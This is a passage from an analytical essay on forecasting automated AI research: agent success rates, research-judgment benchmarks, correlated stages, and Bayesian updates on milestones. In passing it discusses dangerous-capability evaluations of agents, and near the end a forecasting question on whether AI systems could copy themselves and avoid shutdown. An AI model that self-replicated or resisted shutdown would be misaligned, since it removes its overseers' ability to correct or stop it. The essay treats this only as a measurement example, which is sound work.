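For the automated AI researcher, many sceptics would say that the hardest part is research judgment: knowing which questions matter, which ideas to try and what to conclude from the results. OpenAI's November report on its own agents has evidence about both the routine work and the ideas. Unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, to 46%, but the rate depended heavily on the type of work. The table combines the rates that OpenAI put at the top of its report with two more from the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

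| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing the code that serves models to users | 25% |

For broader categories of work between August and October, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

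These numbers only roughly fit the sceptics' view. Watching a training run is easy, but the lowest rate is for serving code, which requires demanding engineering rather than research taste. Some of what still holds the agents back is therefore ordinary difficulty of a kind they have been steadily overcoming.

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of their tasks and serving makes up the rest, their overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. The overall rate could also fall if researchers trust better agents with harder work.

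OpenAI's staff value the agents. In a survey of 101 people in its research organisation, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 30% of the team's computing power. In another comparison, 27 of 28 researchers chose the newest internal model over a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. Sceptics can accept these results, because staff could give the same answers about a very good assistant.

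The interviews about who supplied the ideas are more direct evidence about judgment. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), people who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra said humans came up with all of its central ideas and AI helped implement them. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training (the later stages, which shape a model's behaviour) and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

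Staff generally thought they were better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents produced slop that needed close checking before anyone ran it at scale. One pretraining researcher felt better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

Sceptics think the remarks about Codex deserve more weight than the 46%. Suppose a forecaster gives agents a 20% chance of learning to choose research questions well enough by March 2028. They think the doubling in routine success was 95% likely if agents will learn this in time and 90% likely if they won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so the doubling raises the forecast to 21%. Suppose they also think an agent was 80% likely to have supplied an important idea by now if agents will learn this in time, and 40% likely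 if they won't. The likelihood ratio for such an idea is 2, which on its own would raise the forecast from 20% to 33%.

That second update is probably too large. It rests on a few people's memories of long conversations with a tool they use all day, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the tool had an idea. If a forecaster thinks such stories would appear 60% of the time even if the agents never learn to choose questions well, the forecast rises only to 25%.

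Tasks that are difficult to automate could also constrain progress as they take up a larger share of researchers' time, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports. If agents did three quarters of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only four times as fast. A company could pass many milestones in the automated three quarters without changing that limit.

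### Two tests of research judgment

Researchers have tried to measure this judgment directly, and their results seem to conflict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell a good proposal for AI safety research from a bad one. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were within the margin of error of guessing.

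With so few pairs, each score could easily be off by ten points. Still, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found something very different. They gave models eight research problems, such as choosing data for pretraining or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

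Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results doubled about every 15 months throughout both periods.

Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE but was about level with the best human experts on the four TasteVal problems for which Jaffe and Sherburn report its result separately. Because the same model took both tests, the tests must be measuring different things.

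Feedback is the most important difference. In TasteVal, a model can try an idea, look at the score and try something else, so it can recover from a poor first guess. TASTE requires a choice between two proposals before anyone has run an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, both models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. Models also handled noisy results worse than the best experts did. Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small gain was luck.

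The two tests also score judgment against different standards, results in TasteVal and researchers' opinions in TASTE. Those researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Nobody carried out the projects in the 92 pairs, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right. Baig and colleagues did find flaws in the models' judgment, though. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which researchers had been told not to focus on. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

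Neither result settles how good AI is at having new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final entries by originality, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' entries had no new components either, so the finding isn't strong support for the sceptics. A task limited to forty hours on one chip may simply favour combining known methods well.

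So TasteVal is good evidence that AI can work efficiently on a problem somebody else has chosen, a skill that a full AI researcher would need. It doesn't measure whether AI can choose problems worth solving, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. TASTE comes closer to measuring that, but its standard is shaky and it has few examples. A sceptic can reasonably treat experiment design as nearly finished while holding that nobody has yet measured well how AI chooses problems.

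How much this matters depends on which part limits progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that judgment in large research programmes improves as fast as it does on their eight problems. They note that if skill at choosing problems improves more slowly, the result is an upper bound on the speed of progress.

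## Do the stages succeed and fail together?

A company that does well at one stage of a programme may do well at the next for the same reasons, such as excellent researchers, plenty of money or a sound approach. Each of these is a possible shared cause, an unobserved factor that raises or lowers the chance of success at every stage. People who agree on the chance of success at each stage on its own can still give very different forecasts for the whole programme, because they disagree about how strongly shared causes affect the stages.

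### Strong and weak programmes

Stages are independent if the result of one is no evidence about the others. If a programme has four independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, its chance of passing all four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Now suppose that half of all such programmes are strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, and half are weak, with a 10% chance at every stage. Nobody can tell them apart beforehand, so each stage still has a 50% chance. But the chance of passing all four is much higher:

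0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 32.8%

Passing stage one is good evidence that a programme is strong. Out of 100 programmes, 45 strong ones and 5 weak ones pass it, so a programme that passes has a 90% chance of being strong. Its chance of passing the other three stages is 0.9 × 0.9³ + 0.1 × 0.1³, or 65.6%. If the stages were independent, it would be 12.5%.

| Stages passed so far | Chance of passing all four, if independent | Chance of passing all four, strong and weak programmes |
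|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 32.8% |
| One | 12.5% | 65.6% |
| Two | 25% | 80.0% |
| Three | 50% | 89.9% |

The first success doubles the forecast in both columns, but that adds 33 points if the stages share a cause and 6 if they are independent. The last success adds 10 points with a shared cause and 50 under independence. So a forecaster who believes in a strong shared cause should revise the forecast a lot after the first milestone and much less after the third.

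If the programme misses stage one but can try it again later, its chance of passing the other three falls to about 7%, rather than staying at 12.5% as it would if the stages were independent.

The chain rule gives the right answer in both cases. For the strong and weak programmes, its factors are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 32.8%. Using 50% four times would be wrong, because a programme that passes one stage is more likely to be a strong one. Forecasters who multiply steps have to estimate this dependence themselves. Those who start from past programmes don't, because the share of whole programmes that succeeded already reflects any dependence between stages. Forecasters who extrapolate trends assume that one measured quantity drives many of the stages. Those who think the hardest part decides everything expect it to have little in common with the early stages.

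The result depends heavily on how much the programmes differ. If half are strong, with a 70% chance of passing each stage, and half are weak, with a 30% chance, the average chance of passing all four stages is 12.4%, about twice what it would be if the stages were independent. Over ten stages, the same split makes the chance of passing them all about 14 times as high as under independence.

Stages can also work against each other. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin. If both succeed on heads, the chance of passing both is 1/2. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. Multiplying the separate chances gives 1/4 either way. For two steps with chances p₁ and p₂, the exact figure is:

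P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two results. It is 0.64 for any two stages of the strong and weak programmes. The correlation could be negative if companies spent so much on reaching the first milestone that they had too little left for the second.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, thinks people should avoid multiplying probabilities across long lists of steps altogether. In 2016 he called the practice the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example, described in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each.

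By late March, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. The low starting forecast may have been reasonable, but it was a mistake to assume that a candidate who had already passed four difficult stages would still have only even odds at the fifth.

Someone could have given Trump a 2% chance at the start without making this error. Suppose they thought there was a 4% chance that he was a strong candidate, and that a strong candidate had a 90% chance of passing each stage while a weak one had a 10% chance. His chance of passing all six stages would then be about 2%. After he passed the first four, they would be almost sure that he was strong, and would give him an 81% chance of passing the last two.

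Yudkowsky thought people make several mistakes with such lists:

- They estimate each stage without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded.
- Even when they try to assume it, they change their minds less than they would if they actually saw the successes.
- They leave out alternative routes. Trump won enough delegates at Silver's fifth stage, so the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth never happened.
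- They prefer middling probabilities, so a longer list nearly always gives a lower answer. A sceptic may also be tempted to lengthen it.

His other example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a person frozen after death could be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). He had conditioned each step on the earlier ones, for example by counting the bankruptcy of his cryonics organisation only in cases where society had not already collapsed. He agreed that it is hard to imagine several successes and fully absorb what they would imply, and thought this was a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. But he still preferred them to a single guess about something large and uncertain. He noted that businesses routinely multiply steps to predict how many people will buy something, and that this works fairly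 well. He also wanted more evidence than two examples, one of which nobody can yet check.

Defenders of the method can point out that forecasts may also be too high, because a planner who lists four steps may have forgotten two more. If each missing step has an 80% chance of success once the others succeed, a forecast of 32.8% should be 21%. Writing down the steps at least makes people look for missing ones.

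The order of the stages matters as well. Suppose strong programmes pass an easy first stage 95% of the time and weak ones 85%, while their chances at each of the three later stages stay at 90% and 10%. Passing the first stage then raises the chance of passing the rest only from 36.5% to 38.5%. The shared cause affects the later stages as much as before, but passing the easy stage is weak evidence that a programme is strong. A forecaster who has just learned about the multiple-stage fallacy could easily overreact to such a milestone.

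Both sides of this argument appeared in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. One commenter saw the technical steps in its 0.4% estimate as parts of a single trend. The authors replied that they had already allowed for this, and that they would have put chips and power much lower than 46% if they hadn't assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. The commenter also added three "rerailments", extreme events that could put AI back on course, and gave each a 5% chance, which raised the estimate to 14.2%. Even at 1% each, the estimate would be about 3%, so when a chain of steps is very unlikely to succeed, a few unlikely alternatives can matter more to the forecast than all the steps in the chain.

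### Testing the method on AI agents

Researchers can run an AI agent on a short task a hundred times to check whether multiplying the success rates of its stages gives the right overall probability, which nobody can do with a ten-year programme. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this kind of multiplication to estimate how likely agents were to complete dangerous tasks that they almost never finished. They split each task into ordered milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each, and multiplied the success rates.

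Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked this method on ten small tasks with known success rates. The tasks included fixing a program and following clues through a series of folders, and the agents used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. For each task, they ran 100 complete attempts and 100 attempts at each milestone. They started each later milestone from a run that had passed the previous one, so the agent continued from a state it had actually produced.

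The method did well when a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. The true success rate fell outside the estimated range for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the range for seven tasks, and the estimates were too low. On the folder task, for example, the estimate from the milestones was 39%, but agents reached the right final answer 79% of the time. Højmark and colleagues attributed the underestimates to agents skipping or reordering milestones. Their result therefore supports the chain rule when every step is necessary, and Yudkowsky's complaint about alternative routes when some steps are not.

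Later work has measured how much an agent's steps depend on one another. If the steps are independent, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time has a less than even chance of getting 69 right in a row. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that dependence can make that chance much higher or lower, and that an agent may also recover from a mistake.

Lin and colleagues gave an agent simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, and counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no error, but the true figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the true figure was 27%. The correlation between steps was weak, at 0.035 when they compared only repeated attempts at the same task to remove differences in difficulty. A second model showed no clear correlation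 on this measure. With stricter definitions of a correct step, the correlations for the two models ranged from 0.18 to 0.40.

Agents also sometimes succeed after failing at something that looks essential. In *Imaging-101* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved five of the seven scientific imaging tasks for which it had both a correct plan and correct pieces of code, and three of the 22 for which it had neither. The published percentages imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 for a correct plan and 0.4 for an incorrect one. For the pieces of code, the ratios are 2.0 and 0.8. A correct plan and correct code therefore raise the estimated odds of success by about the same factor, but an incorrect plan lowers them much more than faulty code does.

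### What a failure erases

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses one of Phuong's tasks, which had four milestones. Two Gemini models had each failed all ten attempts at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues had concluded that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700. The new analysis considers an agent that can keep trying. It calculates, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts at individual milestones the agent could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%.

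If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is at least 169 attempts, or 185 according to a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is only 10.

The forty failures can't rule out an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone. At that rate, an agent that starts again after every failure needs four successes in a row, and the chance of that from any given start is about 1 in 16,600. Its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is at most 0.6%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, so its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about 98%.

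These limits also assume that an agent's chance at a milestone never rises above the measured rate, whatever has happened before. A shared cause can break this assumption. Suppose one hidden factor, fixed at the start, decides whether every attempt succeeds. An agent is then as likely to pass four milestones as one, so its chance of passing all four is 8.8% instead of 1 in 16,600, even with no retries. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list among the limitations of their analysis that the tests don't check for this.

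### From short tasks to long programmes

Programmes usually keep most of their progress when an attempt fails. If OpenAI's first attempt at agents that choose their own questions fails, it will still have its research interns. A forecaster should allow for retries when estimating each stage's chance of success. But a major attempt may take months, so a programme with sixteen months left might get three or four tries, compared with an agent's hundred.

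The later factors are also much harder to estimate for a programme than for an agent. Researchers can start an agent at its third milestone and watch what happens, but they can't run the same test on OpenAI in 2027 with working month-long agents. An expert has to imagine that situation, and will probably imagine it as tidier than it would be. Even for short tasks, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) warns that success rates measured on separate inputs may not hold for the states that earlier stages produce.

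Measuring steps separately works best when they are nearly identical. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a random sample of a puzzle's steps to estimate in advance how often a system would solve the whole puzzle. The correct answer to every step was known, and the error rate stayed about the same as the puzzle grew. An AI programme has only a handful of stages, all different, and goes through each of them once.

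So the experiments with agents are good evidence about which mistakes to look for, such as missed routes and ignored dependence, but not about how large those mistakes are. The household tasks don't show that a forecast for OpenAI should double. OpenAI's stages probably share important causes, since the same models, chips and training methods will be used for both the interns and the automated researcher. People disagree about whether those also help an agent choose good questions.

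### A hard problem or a wrong approach

Failures can share a cause too. A company may miss a milestone because its approach was wrong, which mostly hurts that company, or because the problem is hard and every approach will be slow, which lowers everyone's chances.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone working on a problem without knowing whether it is easy or hard. Each approach is either valid or flawed. A flawed approach never works, and a valid one takes longer if the problem is hard. The feasibility formula in the fourth view treated each part separately, but here the unknown difficulty connects all the approaches, so failing with one changes what the solver should think of the others.

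For example, suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. A valid approach takes one year on average if the problem is easy and ten if it is hard. A company works on approach A for two years without success, then on approach B for two more:

| | Approach A is valid | The problem is hard | Expected rate of success with A, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
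| At the start | 50% | 50% | 0.275 |
| After two years on A | 32% | 62% | 0.074 |
| After two more years on B | 36% | 72% | 0.066 |

B's failure is evidence that A is valid, because it suggests that the problem is hard, which would explain more of A's failure so far. But A's expected rate of success falls, since even a valid approach to a hard problem takes a long time to work. A forecaster could therefore become more confident that A will work eventually but less confident that it will work by March 2028.

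In Wu's model, the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and going back to old ones. If the difficulty were known, returning to an abandoned approach would never be worthwhile. A company that revives an old method after a new one fails may therefore be acting sensibly, and forecasters shouldn't assume it is desperate.

Further failure can also make it less likely that the problem is hard. If the company in the example spent twenty years on A alone, the chance that the problem is hard would be only 53%, lower than after two years. A valid approach would probably have worked by then even on a hard problem, so A is almost certainly flawed, and a flawed approach fails whether or not the problem is hard. Several companies failing with different approaches is much better evidence of a hard problem than one company failing for a long time with the same approach.

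### How quickly the first success came

The time a programme takes to reach its first milestone can be as informative as reaching it. Wolf (2018), in *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, studies a project with two stages. A good project can complete both. A bad one can complete the first, though it usually takes longer, and never completes the second. Wolf uses the model to design contracts between investors and entrepreneurs, but its formula works for any forecast of this kind. In odds form it is:

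posterior odds = prior odds × (g/b) × e^(−(g − b)A)

Here g and b are the rates at which good and bad projects pass the first stage, and A is the total effort before the success. Suppose a project has a 25% chance of being good. With steady work, good projects pass the first stage after one year on average and bad ones after three:

| First success comes after | Chance that the project is good, just before | Just after |
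|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 19% | 42% |
| 1 year | 15% | 34% |
| 20 months | 10% | 25% |
| 3 years | 4% | 12% |

The success triples the odds whenever it comes, but the months of waiting before it lower them. The two effects cancel out if the success comes after about twenty months, and a project that succeeds after three years looks only half as promising as it did at the start.

Wolf's model uses effort rather than calendar time, so a forecaster shouldn't treat a deliberate pause as slow progress. If a company reaches a milestone on schedule only by using twice the planned staff and computing power, the forecaster should treat it as a late success.

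The model also assumes that good projects pass the first stage faster, which isn't always true. A team could train its agents narrowly on the kinds of task in the milestone and reach it quickly with a method that is useless for the next stage. Suppose bad projects take six months on average to pass, while good ones still take a year. Passing after three months then lowers the chance that the project is good from 25% to 18%, while passing after a year raises it to 31%.

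## How much should a milestone never reached before move the forecast?

Wong and colleagues could measure how much passing Phase 2 improves a drug's chances because thousands of drugs had reached that stage. Nobody has a list of companies whose agents ran month-long research projects on their own, so nobody can count how many of those companies later automated research completely. A forecaster has to rely on judgment for a milestone like this.

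Asking an expert for several probabilities that have to fit together is better than just asking "How much would this change your mind?", which usually gets a rough guess. If the probabilities conflict, the expert has made a mistake that would not be visible from a single number.

### Writing the milestone

Experts tend to suggest milestones that nobody could score. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). They asked each person which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A team of question writers then turned the suggestions into questions with written tests for whether each event had happened.

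One expert suggested as a milestone AI that plans and is strategically aware, in the sense defined by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The written version requires Carlsmith to say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such a system exists. This is easy to score, but the result depends partly on how cautious Carlsmith is.

Another expert suggested AI systems helping to develop AI systems by 2026. The written version required at least two of these:

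- AI systems have written three review articles published in fairly influential academic journals.
- AI systems alone have written three apps in commercial use.
- More than 70% of the authors of highly cited mechanical engineering articles say they could not do their current research without AI.

None of these is about developing AI, so the answer could be yes even if AI had contributed nothing to AI research. Experts should therefore see the final wording before they give probabilities, because a probability given for the original idea may not apply to the written test.

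The question writers also looked for ways each test could give a misleading yes or no. They adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was nearly certain, since nobody learns much from a question with an obvious answer.

A forecaster might write a milestone for OpenAI that requires its agents to finish, by 30 June 2027 and without human help, a project that would take a skilled researcher a month. The agents would start from a one-paragraph aim supplied by an outside research group, and that group must prefer their result to one from a human researcher given the same aim.

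### Four probabilities that have to agree

Let S stand for the programme's success and M for reaching the milestone. The forecaster gives four probabilities: P(S), P(M), P(S|M) and P(S|not M). Suppose the answers are 20%, 30%, 50% and 15%. Each looks reasonable, but the two possible posteriors still have to average out to the prior:

P(S) = P(M) × P(S|M) + P(not M) × P(S|not M)

The right-hand side is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 15%, or 25.5%, but the forecaster said 20%. They can fix this by raising P(S) to 25.5% or by cutting any one of the other three numbers: P(M) to 14%, P(S|M) to 32%, or P(S|not M) to 7%. The arithmetic doesn't determine which number to change, so they should start with the one they have thought about least.

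*Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives the example of an expert who puts an event at 10%, then considers a related event and gives conditional probabilities that imply 13%. Molly counts this as progress because considering the related event clarified what the expert believes. That is often right, but the 13% is an improvement only if the expert thought more carefully about the conditional probabilities than about the original 10%. People can easily imagine a milestone so vividly that they exaggerate what would follow.

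McCaslin and colleagues asked for only three of the four numbers, and their survey checked that P(M) × P(S|M) was smaller than P(S). A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to success, 50% to the milestone, and 60% to success if the milestone is reached fails this check, because those numbers imply a 30% chance of reaching both the milestone and success, which is higher than the 20% chance of success. Even the superforecasters often failed the check on their first attempt.

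The answers in the OpenAI example would pass, since 15% is less than 20%. The survey would then have calculated P(S|not M) as 7%, and the forecaster might never have noticed that their own answer would have been 15%, so it is worth reading the calculated number back to them. Suppose they then agree that 7% is about right.

### The most a milestone can add

The same equation limits how far good news can raise a forecast. Its last term can't be negative, so P(M) × P(S|M) can't be larger than P(S). Dividing by P(M) gives:

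P(S|M) ≤ P(S) / P(M)

If a forecaster gives a milestone a 70% chance, reaching it can multiply their forecast of success by at most 1/0.7, or 1.43. A forecast of 20% can then rise to at most 29%, and it rises that far only if success requires the milestone. For a milestone with a 30% chance, the limit is a factor of 3.3. A forecaster who gave a milestone a 70% chance and doubles their forecast when it is reached must therefore have been wrong about at least one earlier number.

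The limit depends on P(M), which people can get badly wrong. A late-2025 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked how well the best AI system would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader pointed out that the jump was less dramatic than it looked, because GPT-5.2 had solved five problems out of fifteen and earlier models had solved three between them, but the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

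Suppose the forecaster in the OpenAI example later decides that the milestone was 80% likely all along. If P(S) was 20%, reaching the milestone can raise it to at most 25%, so the earlier 50% was much too high. But if the 50% and the 7% were right, P(S) should have been 41% from the beginning. An unexpected success can therefore mean that the milestone was easier or the programme stronger than people thought. If companies with much weaker research pass the same test within a few weeks, the milestone was probably easy.

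### Asking for the likelihoods separately

Forecasters can also ask how likely the milestone (M) is if the programme eventually succeeds (S) and if it eventually fails. The answers of 20%, 30%, 50% and 7% imply these likelihoods. P(M|S) is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.2, or 75%, and P(M|not S) is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.8, or 19%. The likelihood ratio is 4.

The forecaster should now estimate the two likelihoods without looking at those figures, preferably on another day. They first imagine that it is March 2028 and OpenAI has its automated researcher, and estimate the probability that OpenAI's agents had passed the month-long test by June 2027. This might be 90%. They then estimate the same probability imagining that OpenAI has failed. This might be 40%, because agents could be good at projects that other people choose and still be poor at choosing their own. The likelihood ratio would then be only 2.25.

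| | First answers | After the coherence check | From separate likelihoods | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(S) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| P(M) | 30% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| P(S\|M) | 50% | 50% | 36% | 40% |
| P(S\|not M) | 15% | 7% | 4% | 7% |
| P(M\|S) | not asked | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| P(M\|not S) | not asked | 19% | 40% | 30% |

The second and third columns are each coherent, but reaching the milestone raises the forecast to 50% in one and 36% in the other. Here the forecaster decides that they were too pessimistic about the milestone and underestimated how often failing programmes would reach it, and settles on 40%. Another forecaster might reasonably settle on a different figure.

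Asking how likely a failing programme is to reach the milestone is also a quick way to find out why two people disagree. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report on a workshop about automating AI research. Some observers take the growing use of AI inside AI companies as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The sceptics presumably think companies would be using AI like this even if full automation were decades away, which makes P(M|not S) close to 1. Once both sides know they disagree about this number, they can argue about it directly.

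### Counting the same news twice

Programmes often pass several milestones that amount to much the same achievement. Suppose that a few weeks after the month-long test, a leading conference accepts a paper whose research question came from OpenAI's agents. The forecaster thinks that this acceptance, considered alone, also had an 80% chance of happening if the programme will succeed and a 30% chance if it will fail.

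Passing the test raises the forecast from 20% to 40%, using the likelihood ratio of 2.67. Agents that can finish a month-long project can probably also get a paper accepted, so the forecaster should estimate the chance of the paper among programmes that have already passed the test. If that chance is 95% for programmes that will succeed and 80% for those that will fail, the ratio for the paper is 1.19. The paper then raises the forecast to 44%, rather than the 64% that applying 2.67 again would give.

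McCaslin and colleagues tried to measure this overlap. They chose four alarming events, such as AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts or the internet, and asked superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of the events happening or not happening. Each person's probabilities for the sixteen had to add up to 100%. Seven people answered. On average, if all four events happened, they would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as they did when they answered.

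When the superforecasters had considered the events one at a time, the average multipliers were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Multiplying these gives about 1,400, which would raise their average forecast of 0.25% to an impossible 350% or so. Overlap between the events is one reason for the difference, but a few extreme answers had also inflated the separate averages, and two people raised their forecasts a lot between the surveys.

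Four yes-or-no milestones have sixteen possible combinations of outcomes, which is about as many as anyone can think through, and ten milestones would have 1,024. In an earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants proposed many questions that would resolve by 2030. The organisers said they did not know how strongly the answers were correlated, so they could not say how people would change their minds once several answers were known.

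A milestone can also overlap with the final goal. Molly bans any question that uses all or part of the final question's test. "OpenAI's agents complete a three-month project alone in February 2028" would be almost perfect evidence that the programme will succeed in March, but it would come too late to be useful.

### The METR pilot

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, about milestones in automated AI research. Eight people with experience in AI forecasting or research and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. This was defined as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The participants then estimated the chance again, assuming that AI systems had reached various milestones.

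One of these was AI doing better than human researchers at open-ended research projects that take a month:

| | Median forecast of acceleration | Median if AI reaches the milestone | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% | 1.03 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% | 2.5 |

Each ratio is the new odds divided by the old ones: 0.220 / 0.087 for the superforecasters and 0.258 / 0.250 for the experts.

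Individual forecasts can change a lot while the median barely moves, so a stable median doesn't show that the experts thought the milestone meant nothing. Suppose three experts put the probability of acceleration at 10%, 20% and 30%, and would move to 20.5%, 45% and 15% respectively if AI reached the milestone. Two of them consider it strong evidence for acceleration and one considers it evidence against, yet the median rises only from 20% to 20.5%. A different expert may hold the median forecast after the update, so medians don't have to obey Bayes' rule even if every individual does. The implied ratios are therefore only a rough summary.

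With that caution, the limit on good news can be applied to the superforecasters. A single person who went from 8% to 18% could have given the milestone at most a 44% chance (8/18) beforehand. The experts' figures are compatible with almost any chance, so the experts may have moved so little because they already expected AI to reach the milestone.

If two groups agree on how likely a milestone is, they can't expect the result to bring their forecasts closer on average, because neither can expect its own forecast to move on average. METR concluded that finding out whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration between superforecasters and experts. If AI reaches that milestone, the gap between the groups' medians shrinks from 12 points to 2.5. But suppose both groups give it a 30% chance, and treat each median as one person's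 forecast. If AI then misses the milestone, the superforecasters fall to about 4% and the experts stay at about 20%, so the gap grows to 16 points. Weighted by the chances of the two results, the average gap is still 12 points.

A milestone can be more informative if people disagree about whether anyone will reach it, because the result then favours one side, but the effect may still be small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project, 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe spent eight weeks looking for questions that would settle the disagreement by 2030. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would discover that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

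Participants in the pilot also considered RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Both groups thought they would learn very little from scores above the human level. Many participants already expected such scores by 2027, which limits how much the scores could raise their forecasts. If a high score has a 90% chance, for example, seeing one can raise the forecast by a ninth at most. But one participant gave a high score only "at least 50% chance", and at 50% the forecast could double. That person objected that developers would end up training for a small, fixed set of tasks, even unintentionally, and could get high scores without broader skill. Another thought RE-Bench did not test novelty and open-ended planning well. Both objections are reasons to expect high scores even if research does not accelerate.

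In a third hypothetical result, a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. Given this result, the expert group thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

The pilot's answers came from eighteen people, and the eight experts among them weren't typical AI researchers. Only one had a doctorate in computer science. Some participants also seemed to understand the definition of acceleration differently from the people who wrote it. Any particular likelihood ratio from the pilot is less well supported than its broader finding that month-long projects make a more useful milestone than day-long ones.

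### Measuring the value of a question

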